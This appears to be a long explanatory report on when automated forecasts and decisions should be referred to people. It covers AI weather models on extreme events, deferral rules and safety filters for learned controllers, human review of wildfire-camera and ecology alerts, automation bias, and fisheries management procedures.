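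Small ensembles also leave out rare outcomes. If an outcome has a 1-in-1,000 chance, a 50-run ensemble has about a 5% chance of including it. AI models use so little computing power that they can be run thousands of times. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) describes 7,424 AI forecasts of that summer, which included more extreme heat than either the observations or a conventional ensemble. Extra runs help capture outcomes that a model rarely produces, but they can't correct an error that every run shares.

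### Unfamiliar inputs

Software can also flag inputs that lie too far from the training data. The simplest check stores the highest and lowest training value of each variable. It flags a temperature above the stored maximum but passes new combinations of familiar values, such as a temperature and a wind speed that were each common but never occurred together. A stricter check draws the tightest possible boundary around all the training examples. With many thousands of variables, however, ordinary new weather is also likely to fall outside that boundary, so the check would flag far too much.

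Either version would have struggled with the defective FourCastNet. Sun and colleagues started some forecasts a day before each storm reached the strength they had removed from the training data, so the input was familiar and the storm became unfamiliar only later in the forecast. They started others a day after that point, when the input was already unlike any tropical storm in the training data. Even then, a worldwide check of the pressure range would have passed the input, because the training data included equally low pressures from storms outside the tropics.

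An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a bad forecast. When the researchers removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model still showed some skill there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, perhaps for the same reason. Sending a flagged forecast to a forecaster therefore makes more sense than discarding it.

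### When to refer a case to a person

The computer scientist C. K. Chow published the classic deferral rule in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and a referral has a loss of *d*. If the model gives its most likely answer a probability of *p*, answering has an average loss of 1 − *p*. Referral therefore has the lower loss when *p* is below 1 − *d*.

With *d* = 0.1, the system refers every case in which the highest probability is below 0.9. For example, if software that scans camera images for wildfire smoke gives "no smoke" a probability of 95%, answering has an expected loss of 0.05, compared with 0.1 for a referral, so the software answers. At 80%, answering would have an expected loss of 0.2, so it refers the image to a person.

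This version of the rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. A missed fire is much worse than a false alarm, so suppose we assign it a cost of 20. If the software answers "no smoke" for the image with a 5% chance of smoke, the expected cost is then 0.05 × 20 = 1, ten times the cost of referral. With these costs, the software should refer every image in which the chance of smoke is between 0.5% and 90%. That may be more images than the staff can examine, so the fire agency has to decide how many missed fires it will risk to keep the workload manageable.

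The rule also depends on the model's probabilities. If the model assigns 95% probability to its answers on unfamiliar images but is right only 70% of the time, it will answer them with an average penalty of 0.3, even in the simple version where every mistake has a penalty of 1.

Chow's referral cost is fixed, which treats a person as equally helpful on every case. Learned deferral instead estimates, for each case, whether the model or a person is more likely to be right. Developers train the system on cases with the model's answer, a person's answer and the truth. If the person is right with probability *h* and their time costs *c*, a referral costs *c* + (1 − *h*). The system refers the case when *h* − *c* is greater than *p*, the model's probability of being right.

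Suppose each referral to a reviewer carries a penalty of 0.02, on a scale where an error counts as 1. On night images, the model is right 80% of the time and reviewers are right 75% of the time. Chow's rule with *d* = 0.1 would refer these images, but learned deferral would leave them to the model. On hazy afternoons, the model is right 92% of the time, while reviewers who can check a second camera are right 99% of the time. The model would answer under Chow's rule, but learned deferral would send these images to a reviewer. Learned deferral needs many cases that people have also judged, though, and there are few for rare disasters. Its estimates also go out of date when the staff or their tools change.

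### Safety filters for control actions

A controller that adjusts a power plant every few minutes can't refer each decision to a person. Engineers can instead put a safety filter between the learned policy and the machinery. If the policy proposes an action outside the permitted limits, the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed action. If a gate may open to at most 60% and the policy proposes 75%, the filter sends 60%.

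*Scheduling of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kwon and Kim, 2026) tested this approach on a simulated 100-megawatt plant that pumps water uphill when electricity is cheap and generates power when it is expensive. One learned policy offers power to the market a day ahead, and another adjusts the output every five minutes.

The turbine can't run steadily at very low power, so at any moment it can generate either nothing or an amount between a minimum and a maximum. These limits shift with the difference in height between the two reservoirs' water levels. If the minimum is 40 megawatts and the policy offers 30, the filter changes the offer to zero rather than to 40, the nearest permitted amount. Reducing an offer, unlike increasing it, can't push the reservoir towards its storage limits.

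The researchers added two other safeguards. A mask restricts what the policies can propose, which leaves the filter to handle offers that become undeliverable as the water level changes. Near the end of the day, a fixed controller takes over to return the reservoir to 25% of its usable storage.

A simpler approach would penalise undeliverable offers during training and leave the policy to learn to avoid them. Park and colleagues trained three versions of each design and tested them on the same 48 simulated days:

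| | Masks and filter | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily revenue | $7,583 | $4,270 |
| Undeliverable power on a median day | 0 | about 6 megawatt-hours |
| Variation in revenue between trained versions (standard deviation) | $367 | $1,146 |

The penalty worked poorly because offering power it couldn't deliver cost the plant little. If the plant sells 30 megawatt-hours in the day-ahead market at $40 each and then can't generate them, it has to buy them back at the real-time price. That price also averages about $40, so the plant loses almost nothing and sometimes makes a profit. The market operator leaves it to the plant's owner to check whether the water level will allow delivery.

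These results come from synthetic prices and a simulator that uses the same physics as the filter. At a real plant, a worn turbine or a faulty level gauge could make the filter's limits wrong. A filter also enforces only the limits it is given. The limits in this study covered power, its rate of change and storage, so a plant that discharges into a river would need further limits to protect people and fish downstream.

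The same researchers also tried giving the learned policy less authority. In Kwon, Park and Kim (2026), *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning*, a conventional controller operates the gate and keeps the plant's average power on target. The learned policy adjusts only the pump's speed, within a range that the conventional controller can always offset. In simulation, this arrangement reduced a combined measure of inefficiency and wear by up to about 56%.

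### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

Weather forecasts can't have a filter of this kind because nobody can list the acceptable forecasts in advance. Their safety depends more on how well the model itself predicts extreme weather.

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest test of the earlier AI models. For each month and each cell of a global grid, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. They then identified every time conditions over land broke one of these records in 2018 or 2020. In 2020 alone, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring grid cells.

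Across all weather conditions, GraphCast and Fuxi, a model from a team in Shanghai, mostly beat the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based model, and Pangu-Weather beat it on wind. For record-breaking weather, the physics-based model was more accurate than the AI models at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft limit.

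Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called the study a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly, as Tandon (2026) reported in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University, who was not involved, told her that the three AI models belonged to an older generation. Each produces a single forecast rather than an ensemble.

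A single forecast can look worse than it is. Like the European AI model that understated hurricane winds, these models were trained to minimise squared error, so each forecast is an average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of 44°C and a 70% chance of 38°C, the forecast will be 39.8°C. If the temperature then reaches 44°C, the forecast will seem 4.2 degrees too cool, even though it was based on the correct odds.

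Scoring only the occasions when a record fell also favours models that predict too many records, because it ignores their false alarms. Zhang and colleagues ran further tests that counted false alarms, and the physics-based model still won. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They converted every model's forecasts for 2020 into probabilities by the same statistical method and scored them on all days. GraphCast and Fuxi were then the most informative about extremes in most settings. However, they fitted the conversion to the same data they used for scoring, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contained, which is more than a forecaster could have extracted at the time.

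University researchers, rather than the companies that built the models, have published most of this defence. DeepMind has moved from single forecasts to ensembles. Wessel and colleagues tested two of these, WeatherGen and the newer WeatherNext 2, on temperatures over land in 2022. They compared both models with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, in its raw form and after a common statistical correction.

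| Ensemble | Improvement in record forecasts, three days ahead | Records hotter than every run | Records observed ÷ records forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | baseline | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The improvement is in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In the last column, a value of 1 is ideal. The raw physics-based ensemble scored 1.14 for the hottest tenth of conditions and 1.48 for records, so its probabilities became less reliable as the heat became more extreme. WeatherNext 2's probabilities stayed close to ideal throughout.

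The ranking depends partly on the data used as the truth. The AI ensembles lost much of their advantage when measured against ERA5, and the physics-based ensemble was better at forecasting three days ahead whether a record would be broken. The AI ensembles led again when the forecasts were measured against 5,778 weather stations. About half of the station records were still hotter than every AI run, while 62–63% were hotter than every run of the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses are probably unavoidable, because a grid cell covers a wide area and a thermometer measures one spot.

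*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on weather well beyond the old records, at two to ten days ahead in 2022. For heat, the AI ensembles' lead over the physics-based ensemble grew with the margin above the old record, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues had found for single forecasts. For wind, the lead shrank as the margin grew. Part of the lead on heat arose because the physics-based ensemble predicted too many extreme records, whereas Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted too few records overall. The two studies used different grids and reference data, so both findings may be right, but forecasters can't derive one simple correction from them.

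Results for tropical cyclones are also mixed. Chalumeau and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 gave better location forecasts than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they scored in 2025. But both it and WeatherGen forecast peak winds that were too weak, and WeatherNext 2's ensemble spread was still poorly calibrated.

### Confidence when the stakes are highest

The newer ensembles have largely overturned the claim that AI models can't forecast heat beyond past records. It is harder to establish whether a model's probabilities can be trusted for the rarest disasters, because testing calibration takes many cases. There were hundreds of thousands of local heat records in 2022, but Sun and colleagues had only 20 Category 5 storms from six years. If a model gives some outcome a 5% chance in each of 20 storms, it should happen about once. If the true chance is 10%, it should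 happen about twice, and 20 storms are too few to tell the two apart with any confidence.

Deferral rules have the same problem. Suppose an agency had applied Chow's rule to the defective FourCastNet, using the share of forecasts that predicted an outcome as its probability. None of the 255 forecasts predicted that Lee would become a Category 5 storm, so the system would have assigned a 100% probability to Lee staying below Category 5 and referred nothing. It would, however, have referred a close call between a weak storm and a slightly stronger one, where a mistake would have done much less harm.

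FourCastNet is an older model, and the researchers removed storms that a working forecast system would have learned from. But none of the three October 2026 studies retrained a newer ensemble without strong storms, so it is unclear whether WeatherNext 2 would predict a storm stronger than any in its training data, or at least widen its spread enough to warn forecasters.

Until someone runs that experiment, agencies have good reason to base some referrals on the possible harm, regardless of the model's confidence. For example, software could send a forecaster every tropical storm that might approach a populated coast, even when every model run predicts it will stay weak. Zhang and colleagues also recommend that weather services keep running physics-based models alongside the AI ones, which would give the forecaster an independent forecast for comparison.

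## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Referring a doubtful case to a person helps only if that person judges it better than the software did. Fire agencies routinely use software to scan images from mountaintop cameras for smoke, and a person decides whether each alert deserves a response. That person can reject a false alert but has little chance of catching a fire that the software never flagged.

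### From camera image to fire crew

On a March afternoon in 2026, software flagged what looked like smoke on a camera feed from Coconino National Forest in Arizona. Analysts confirmed that it wasn't cloud or dust, then alerted the state's forest service and its largest electric utility (Pineda and Peterson, 2026, *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI*). Firefighters contained the blaze, known as the Diamond Fire, before it grew past 7 acres.

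The utility is a customer of Pano AI, a San Francisco company whose analysts work around the clock. They review time-lapse footage along with each alert, and dismiss clouds and other false alerts before customers hear of them, according to FireRescue1. Time-lapse helps because smoke keeps rising from one spot while a cloud drifts across the view. The fire agency then decides what to send, and the utility decides whether to switch off its power lines, as WHQR (2026) reported. The analysts' screening spares the agency many false alarms, but it also means that a private company's analyst could dismiss a real fire without the agency knowing there had been an alert.

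Staff at CAL FIRE, California's fire agency, check alerts from ALERTCalifornia, a network of about 1,240 cameras. CBS News described a case in which a camera stopped its sweep and zoomed in on an anomaly. Scott Slumpff, a CAL FIRE battalion chief, confirmed that it was a fire and sent crews immediately. The local dispatch centre had not known about the fire.

After reviewers confirm a fire, someone still has to decide how to respond. Patrick Roberts, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Pineda and Peterson that a detection doesn't settle whether to send help, keep watching or consider an evacuation. Checking an alert also uses up some of the lead time it provides. The Arizona utility says its alerts arrive about 45 minutes before the first 911 call on average.

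Some fires never reach a reviewer because they start too far from a camera. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) examined 817 fires that started in California in 2024 and found that only 49.8% were within 10 km of an ALERTCalifornia camera. Even with a generous range of 32 km, the cameras would have missed 7% of the fires.

Software also misses smoke that is in view. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes two small detectors tuned to catch 95% of images containing fire or smoke. They caught over 99% of the images with both, but only about 92% and 91% of those with smoke alone, which is often the first sign of a fire. In *AI4Fire* (2026), six general-purpose AI models did much worse on a different set of images, catching between 51% and 64% of the 112 that showed smoke. When given a reference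 image for comparison, they caught between 55% and 74%, but four of the six raised more false alarms.

### Why accurate software produces mostly false alerts

Fires are so rare among the images that even a tiny error rate produces more false alerts than real ones. In an invented example, software checks 1,000 cameras once a minute, or 1.44 million images a day. It raises false alarms on 0.01% of them, or 144, and detects two real fires, so only about 1.4% of its 146 alerts are real. An analyst who dismissed every alert without looking would be right more than 98% of the time.

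Suppose instead that the analyst examines every alert and correctly judges 95% of the real ones and 95% of the false ones. On an average day, about 7 false alarms and 1.9 real fires reach a dispatcher, so about a fifth of the alerts the dispatcher receives are real. An alert that passes review is 15 times more likely to be real than an unreviewed one, but the analyst also dismisses one in 20 detected fires.

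California's figures are similar in scale, with the network producing more than 7 million images a day, according to Microsoft. CAL FIRE's Phillip SeLegue said the system alerted the agency to 3,600 fires in 2025, over half of them before any 911 call, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *AI camera network expands wildfire detection across California*. That is about 10 fires a day, or one for every 700,000 images. SeLegue did not give the number of false alarms. At the invented false-alarm rate of 0.01%, there would be 700 a day, and again only about 1.4% of alerts would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the software could raise only one false alarm per 700,000 images.

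Developers can add a second filter for alerts before a human reviews them. Portugal's CICLOPE system watches over 2.7 million hectares for wildfires. It uses hand-written rules to flag sudden changes in brightness, and an operator checks each alert. Gonçalves, Brandão and Ferreira (2024) report in *Wildfire Detection With Deep Learning* that the rules catch most real fires but raise so many false alarms that the real ones get lost among them. The researchers trained a model to re-examine the alerts, and in tests only 0.2% of those it accepted were false.

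Operators should not expect the 0.2% figure in practice, because about 56% of the test images showed real fires. In the test, it meant that the filter let through about one of roughly 395 false alarms. If the towers produced 1,000 false alarms for every real fire (another invented figure), two or three false alarms would pass the filter for each real fire, and about 70% of accepted alerts would be false. The filter would still be well worth having, since it would remove more than 99% of the false alarms.

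### Alarm fatigue, automation bias and loss of skill

People who receive many false alarms begin to respond more slowly or less often, which is known as alarm fatigue. In a 1995 experiment, the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. Most students' response rates roughly matched the share of alarms they expected to be real. An analyst who responded the same way to the wildfire alerts in the first example would ignore nearly all of them, including the real ones.

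The workload can be heavy even when agencies plan for it. Ontario's natural resources ministry (OMNR) tested an earlier smoke-detection system in a pilot due to end in 2010. The ministry estimated that one operator could monitor 8 to 16 cameras if there were fewer than two alarms a minute. At that limit, the operator would judge 960 alarms in an eight-hour shift. In the Portuguese images, false alarms were most common between 8 and 10 a.m., while real fires were more common between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. Operators may therefore spend the morning dismissing fog and be least attentive when real fires are more common.

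Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to overlook problems because the machine didn't flag them (errors of omission). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

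Experts can trust AI too much or too little. Dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI, according to a summary in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

A fire analyst could make both mistakes in the same shift, by dismissing real alerts after a run of false ones and by assuming there is no fire because a camera has sent no alert. The second mistake is harder to measure. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy with the general public, but participants always saw a recommendation, so the experiment could measure only errors of commission. An experiment on missed fires would need to include smoke that the software had failed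 to flag.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to spot such errors. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how automation takes over the routine work that keeps people in practice, then leaves them to handle the rare cases in which it fails. Some of the best recent evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. A fire agency could test its own analysts by having them search unmarked footage a few times a year.

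### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. The paper expressed each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

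People with AI did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, with an average *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is demanding because the researchers could see afterwards which was better, whereas an agency has to choose in advance.

The average combines two opposite effects. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Both patterns appeared in one set of experiments. People identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that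 people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

There were signs that these losses might be fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction when it considered only studies from 2022 and 2023. However, the same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, with an almost entirely new set of studies, and found a larger loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) reported the results in *AutoAnalysis*:

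| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The last figure for 2026 is based on only 171 effect sizes, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. Still, almost entirely different studies gave a similar result, which makes it less likely that the first result was due to which studies happened to exist at the time.

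Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) dispute what the 2024 result means. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants typically had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. In those conditions, people working with AI did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12). Without feedback they did worse (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

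Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss (−0.31), and explanations with feedback were associated with an uncertain gain (0.30). None of the experiments varied feedback alone, so other differences between the studies could have caused this result. Berger and colleagues have good reason to doubt that the average loss applies to experienced staff, but they have not shown that experience removes it.

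These results imply that an agency using wildfire cameras should test its software and its analysts separately before assuming that human review improves accuracy. It should also count missed fires and false alarms separately.

### Errors that only a specialist notices

Some mistakes are obvious to anyone who looks, but others only to someone who knows the subject, and Seto (2026) documented both kinds in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Reproducible Human-in-the-Loop Environmental Health Research*. Seto, a professor of environmental health, had a language-model agent analyse Superfund sites, the most contaminated places in the United States, to find out where a family of nitrogen-containing chemicals threatened human health.

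One piece of code for an interactive map used outdated commands and failed to run, so anyone could see that it was wrong. Another searched only four north-western states, although Seto also wanted national results. A careful reader who knew no chemistry could have caught that by looking at the list of states.

The agent also grouped the sites by the chemicals found there, but it worked from a table with a separate row for each chemical in each material. A site with benzidine in both soil and groundwater therefore counted twice. The agent finished the analysis and drew the charts without detecting the error. Seto caught it because the number of sites in the groups did not match the 181 he had already found. Software could have made that comparison automatically, but understanding why the numbers differed required knowing how the government records contamination.

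The most specialised error was in the choice of chemicals. The agent interpreted "nitrogenous organic chemicals" more broadly than Seto intended, and its list would have looked reasonable to most readers. He replaced the phrase with the registry numbers of 15 chemicals. The code ran without errors, but an agency using the original list could have sent investigators to the wrong sites.

Seto writes that systematic reviews show people and AI together consistently outperforming either alone on complex tasks, but the two meta-analyses contradict this. His own case is more persuasive, although it covers only one project and he gives no error rate. He knew the data well, wrote code himself and checked each stage before the next began, so a reviewer who saw only the finished charts would probably have caught much less.

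The British Bat Survey uses specialists where they are most useful. Volunteers put out sound recorders, and a machine-learning model called BatDetect2 identifies species from images of the calls. Ecologists then check uncertain calls and, in particular, species that are rare or hard to identify (Ammar, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology*). The Bat Conservation Trust, a charity, is responsible for processing and verifying the records, which contribute to national population trends and conservation assessments.

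Reported detections of rare species need extra checks for the same reason that wildfire alerts do. Suppose the recorders pick up 10,000 calls from common bats and 20 from a rare one. If the model finds all 20 but also mistakes 0.5% of the common calls for the rare species, it will report 70 rare calls, of which 50 are wrong. An ecologist can correct these errors by checking 70 recordings instead of 10,020. A non-specialist would struggle, because some British bats, such as *Myotis* species, have very similar calls.

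This approach is less likely to catch the opposite mistake, where the model confidently labels a rare bat as a common one. The call is neither uncertain nor listed as rare, so it may never reach an ecologist. Checking a random sample of confident identifications of common species would show how often this happens.

### Deforestation alerts and embargoes in Brazil

A mistaken deforestation alert can lead to a farmer losing the use of their land, which is more serious than the time a crew wastes on a false wildfire alert. Brazil's space research institute, INPE, frequently publishes alerts of forest clearing through its DETER system. Its analysts have traditionally traced the clearings by eye on satellite images, so people do much of the detection as well as the review. INPE cannot punish anyone, but inspectors at IBAMA, the federal environmental agency, can remotely impose an embargo that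 bars the use of illegally cleared land.

A satellite image can show that the trees are gone, but not who cut them down or whether the owner had a permit, so the inspector has to compare it with permit records and a national register of rural properties. Landholders declare their own boundaries in that register, and neighbouring claims can overlap. An alert can therefore be accurate about the clearing and still lead to an embargo against the wrong person.

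Under a 2008 federal decree, a landholder who receives a penalty has 20 days to submit a defence, such as a permit or evidence that the clearing was on someone else's property. The environmental authority decides whether to lift an embargo, and the landholder can also go to court. Because the embargo is already in force, someone penalised by mistake suffers its effects while the case continues. If embargoes took effect only after every appeal had finished, people who had cleared forest illegally could keep profiting from the land in the meantime. Remote embargoes let a small number of inspectors cover a huge area, but landholders then have to point out some of the facts that an inspector might have found on a visit.

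### Conditions under which review works

Reviewers need time, but researchers disagree about how much difference it makes on its own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that the effect of time pressure seems to vary with the task. The evidence that checking should be easy is stronger. People in the experiment with 2,784 participants corrected fewer errors when corrections took more effort, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking an answer was easier than solving the task from scratch. A few seconds of time-lapse footage probably helps a fire analyst more than a written explanation of why the software reported smoke.

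Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the model. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its answer. Deciding first is difficult with wildfire alerts, because an alert reveals what the software concluded. An agency could mix some unflagged images and old footage of real fires into the queue, which would also show how often its analysts miss smoke. A second camera or a 911 call provides a more direct check.

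People and models that learn from the same material may not judge independently. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that they may agree because both rely on the same data or assumptions. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, for example, human labellers had marked a plume from a power station's cooling towers as smoke. A detector trained on such labels could repeat the mistake, and a reviewer who also mistook such plumes for smoke would approve it.

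Reviewers need the authority to refuse an output to stop a bad one, but having that authority doesn't ensure that they judge correctly. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the human–AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, but on average the combinations did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Dividing the work may be more effective than giving a person the final decision on all of it. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although that comparison can't show that the division caused the improvement. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned the parts in advance, which is too few to settle the question.

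Reviewers get feedback on their decisions only if someone finds out the right answer. Hurricane forecasters, who still beat the models at some tasks, soon learn whether they were right. A fire crew that arrives at a column of dust can tell the analyst that the alert was false. But if the analyst dismisses a real fire, nobody discovers the error unless someone traces a later report back to the original alert. Feedback is harder to get in the bat survey, because nobody can go back and identify a bat that flew past a recorder months ago. The ecologist's answer becomes training data for the model, so the model could repeat the ecologist's mistakes in future identifications.

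Reviewers may also be more careful when they have to answer for their accuracy. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that automation bias fell when researchers made participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. It also reports that people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too heavily more often than novices or experts did. Reviewers' decisions also depend on what their employer measures. If a fire agency counted only needless callouts, its analysts would have a reason to dismiss faint smoke, so it should also count the real fires they rejected.

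## Fishing quotas: decision rules agreed in advance

A catch limit is the total weight of fish that all fleets may take. Several fisheries commissions make most of the judgments behind it years ahead, by agreeing on a management procedure that specifies the data, analysis and formula used to calculate it. Scientists test the procedure in simulation before the commission adopts it, then calculate each limit by entering the latest survey results. Most of these procedures are formulas that people wrote, not learned models, and anyone with the data can work through them in a spreadsheet.

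### Building and testing a procedure

Without a procedure agreed in advance, scientists estimate the size of a stock and governments then negotiate a catch limit, knowing what each tonne is worth to their own fleets. ICCAT (2023), the commission for Atlantic tunas, acknowledged that it had often struggled to set limits this way. One example of the alternative is the procedure it first adopted for Atlantic bluefin tuna in 2022.

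Managers began by setting goals and an acceptable level of risk. They wanted each of the two bluefin stocks to have at least a 60% chance of being healthy after 30 years, with enough spawning fish and fleets not catching them too fast. They accepted at most a 15% chance of a stock falling below a danger level at any time between years 11 and 30. Within those bounds, they wanted catches to be as high as possible. They also wanted catch limits to rise by no more than 20% and fall by no more than 35% from one three-year period to the next.

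Scientists then built 48 simulated versions of the bluefin population, because nobody knows exactly how the real one behaves. In each simulated year, the computer generates imperfect survey data, the candidate rule turns the data into a catch limit, the fleet fishes, and the population grows or shrinks. The scientists ran each rule 48 times on each population, for a total of 2,304 simulated futures per rule. They know the true number of fish in a simulation, so they can count how often a rule leads to trouble. Managers reviewed the results at four meetings in 2022, and the commission adopted one rule.

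Whether a rule meets the 15% risk limit depends on which populations the scientists include. If all 48 count equally, a rule could drive the stock below the danger level every time in seven of them, never do so in the other 41, and still pass with a risk of 14.6%. That might be acceptable if the seven are far-fetched, but not if one of them turns out to match the real stock.

### A harvest rule in numbers

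NAFO, the fisheries organisation for the Northwest Atlantic, adopted an especially simple rule for Greenland halibut in 2010:

new limit = old limit × (1 + λ × slope)

The slope is the recent yearly trend in the surveys. The multiplier λ is 1 when the trend is upward and 2 when it is downward, so the limit falls faster than it rises. No change may exceed 5%. Suppose the old limit is 15,000 tonnes. If the surveys are rising by 3% a year, the new limit is 15,450 tonnes. If they are falling by 2%, the multiplier doubles that to a 4% cut, and the new limit is 14,400 tonnes. If they are falling by 10%, the formula gives a 20% cut, but the cap reduces it to 5%, and the new limit is 14,250 tonnes.

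The current halibut rule is slightly more complicated, and NAFO's *Report of the Scientific Council Meeting* (2026) works through it for 2027. The 2026 limit was 14,729 tonnes. The first half of the rule compares the last three years of surveys with a target level. The surveys were 6.6% above the target, and the rule raises the limit by 15% of that gap, which gives 14,876 tonnes. The second half uses the five-year trend, which was slightly upward, and gives 14,928 tonnes. The rule averages the two figures and multiplies the result by 0.963, so the limit for 2027 is 14,351 tonnes.

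Both halves of the rule gave an increase, but the limit still fell. Scientists had tuned the multiplier, along with two other numbers, so that the simulated stock would reach its target size by 2044. As a result, the limit rises only if the two halves give an average increase of more than 3.8%. NAFO's report describes the cut as less than 1%, but it is 2.6%. This error doesn't affect the limit, and any reader can find it from the published figures. It would be much harder to check a limit that governments had negotiated in private or a neural network had produced.

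### When scientists can set the rule aside

A formula will produce a quota even when something has happened that nobody simulated. Commissions therefore agree in advance on how to recognise exceptional circumstances, which are conditions outside those for which they tested the procedure. CCSBT, the commission for southern bluefin tuna, has one of the most detailed processes for doing this.

Every year, its scientific committee checks whether the data, the fish population or the fishery has changed substantially, and whether fleets have caught more than the limit. It applies a numerical test to the catch for a given amount of fishing effort and to an estimate of the number of young fish from gene tagging, in which scientists take DNA from live fish and look for the same fish in later catches. If either measurement falls outside the range that contained 95% of the simulated values, that may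 count as exceptional. The test serves the same purpose as a check for unfamiliar inputs to a weather model.

The committee also carries out a full stock assessment every three years, and every six years it reviews whether the procedure is on course to rebuild the stock. It avoids doing either in a year when the formula produces a new limit. If the review finds that the procedure needs replacing, developing a new one takes two or three years.

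Exceptional circumstances don't automatically change the limit. The scientific committee first considers how severe they are, then advises the commission, which makes the decision. The committee may recommend only more data or an early review. If the limit looks dangerously high, the formula's figure becomes a maximum, and an urgent assessment determines how far below it to set the limit. If the limit looks too low, the formula's figure can serve as a minimum.

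The process explicitly excludes small adjustments, which CCSBT calls "tinkering". The simulations tested the catch limits set by the formula. If governments added 3% in a good year and refused a cut in a bad one, they would be using a different rule whose risks nobody had measured.

In 2012, an aerial survey of young tuna produced a very low figure, at the edge of the tested range. The committee examined other evidence on young fish and noted that the procedure then in use had coped with poor breeding years in simulations. It recommended leaving the catch limit unchanged and studying the environmental and fishery data further. A committee without an agreed process might have demanded an immediate cut. In other years, the committee did find exceptional circumstances, some favourable and some unfavourable, but it never recommended changing the limit set by that procedure. The commission accepted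 its advice.

This restraint is sensible, because false alarms are inevitable. Even if the simulations are perfect, one measurement in 20 will fall outside a 95% range by chance. With two independent measurements a year, this will happen about once a decade. But on this record the process is partly untested, since CCSBT describes no occasion on which scientists recommended an override and the commission had to act on it.

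### Who controls the exit

NAFO (2024) and ICCAT use similar tests but draw the lines in different places.

| | Southern bluefin tuna | Greenland halibut | Atlantic bluefin tuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested range | 95%, for each measurement | 90%, for the combined surveys | 95%, for the combined indices |
| Missing data | Too little to calculate a limit | More than two of five surveys in the latest year, or more than two years in five from one survey | Three of ten indices in one year, or two for two years running |
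| Catch above the limit | Scientists judge | Scientists judge | 20% or more |

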